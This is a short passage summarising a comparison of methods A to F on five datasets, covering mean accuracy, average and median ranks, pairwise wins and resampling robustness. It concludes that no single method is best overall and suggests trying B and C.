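> D has the highest mean accuracy (81.2%), the measure chosen before the experiments. Its lead depends on dataset 3 and holds in 60% of resamples. B has the best average rank, C has the best median rank, and A beats each other method in pairwise comparisons on at least three of the five datasets. The results do not identify a best method overall. B outperforms E and F on every dataset, so neither is worth using where B is available. C is among the top two on datasets 1 to 3 and last on datasets 4 and 5. Users who can test two methods on their own data should try B and C.
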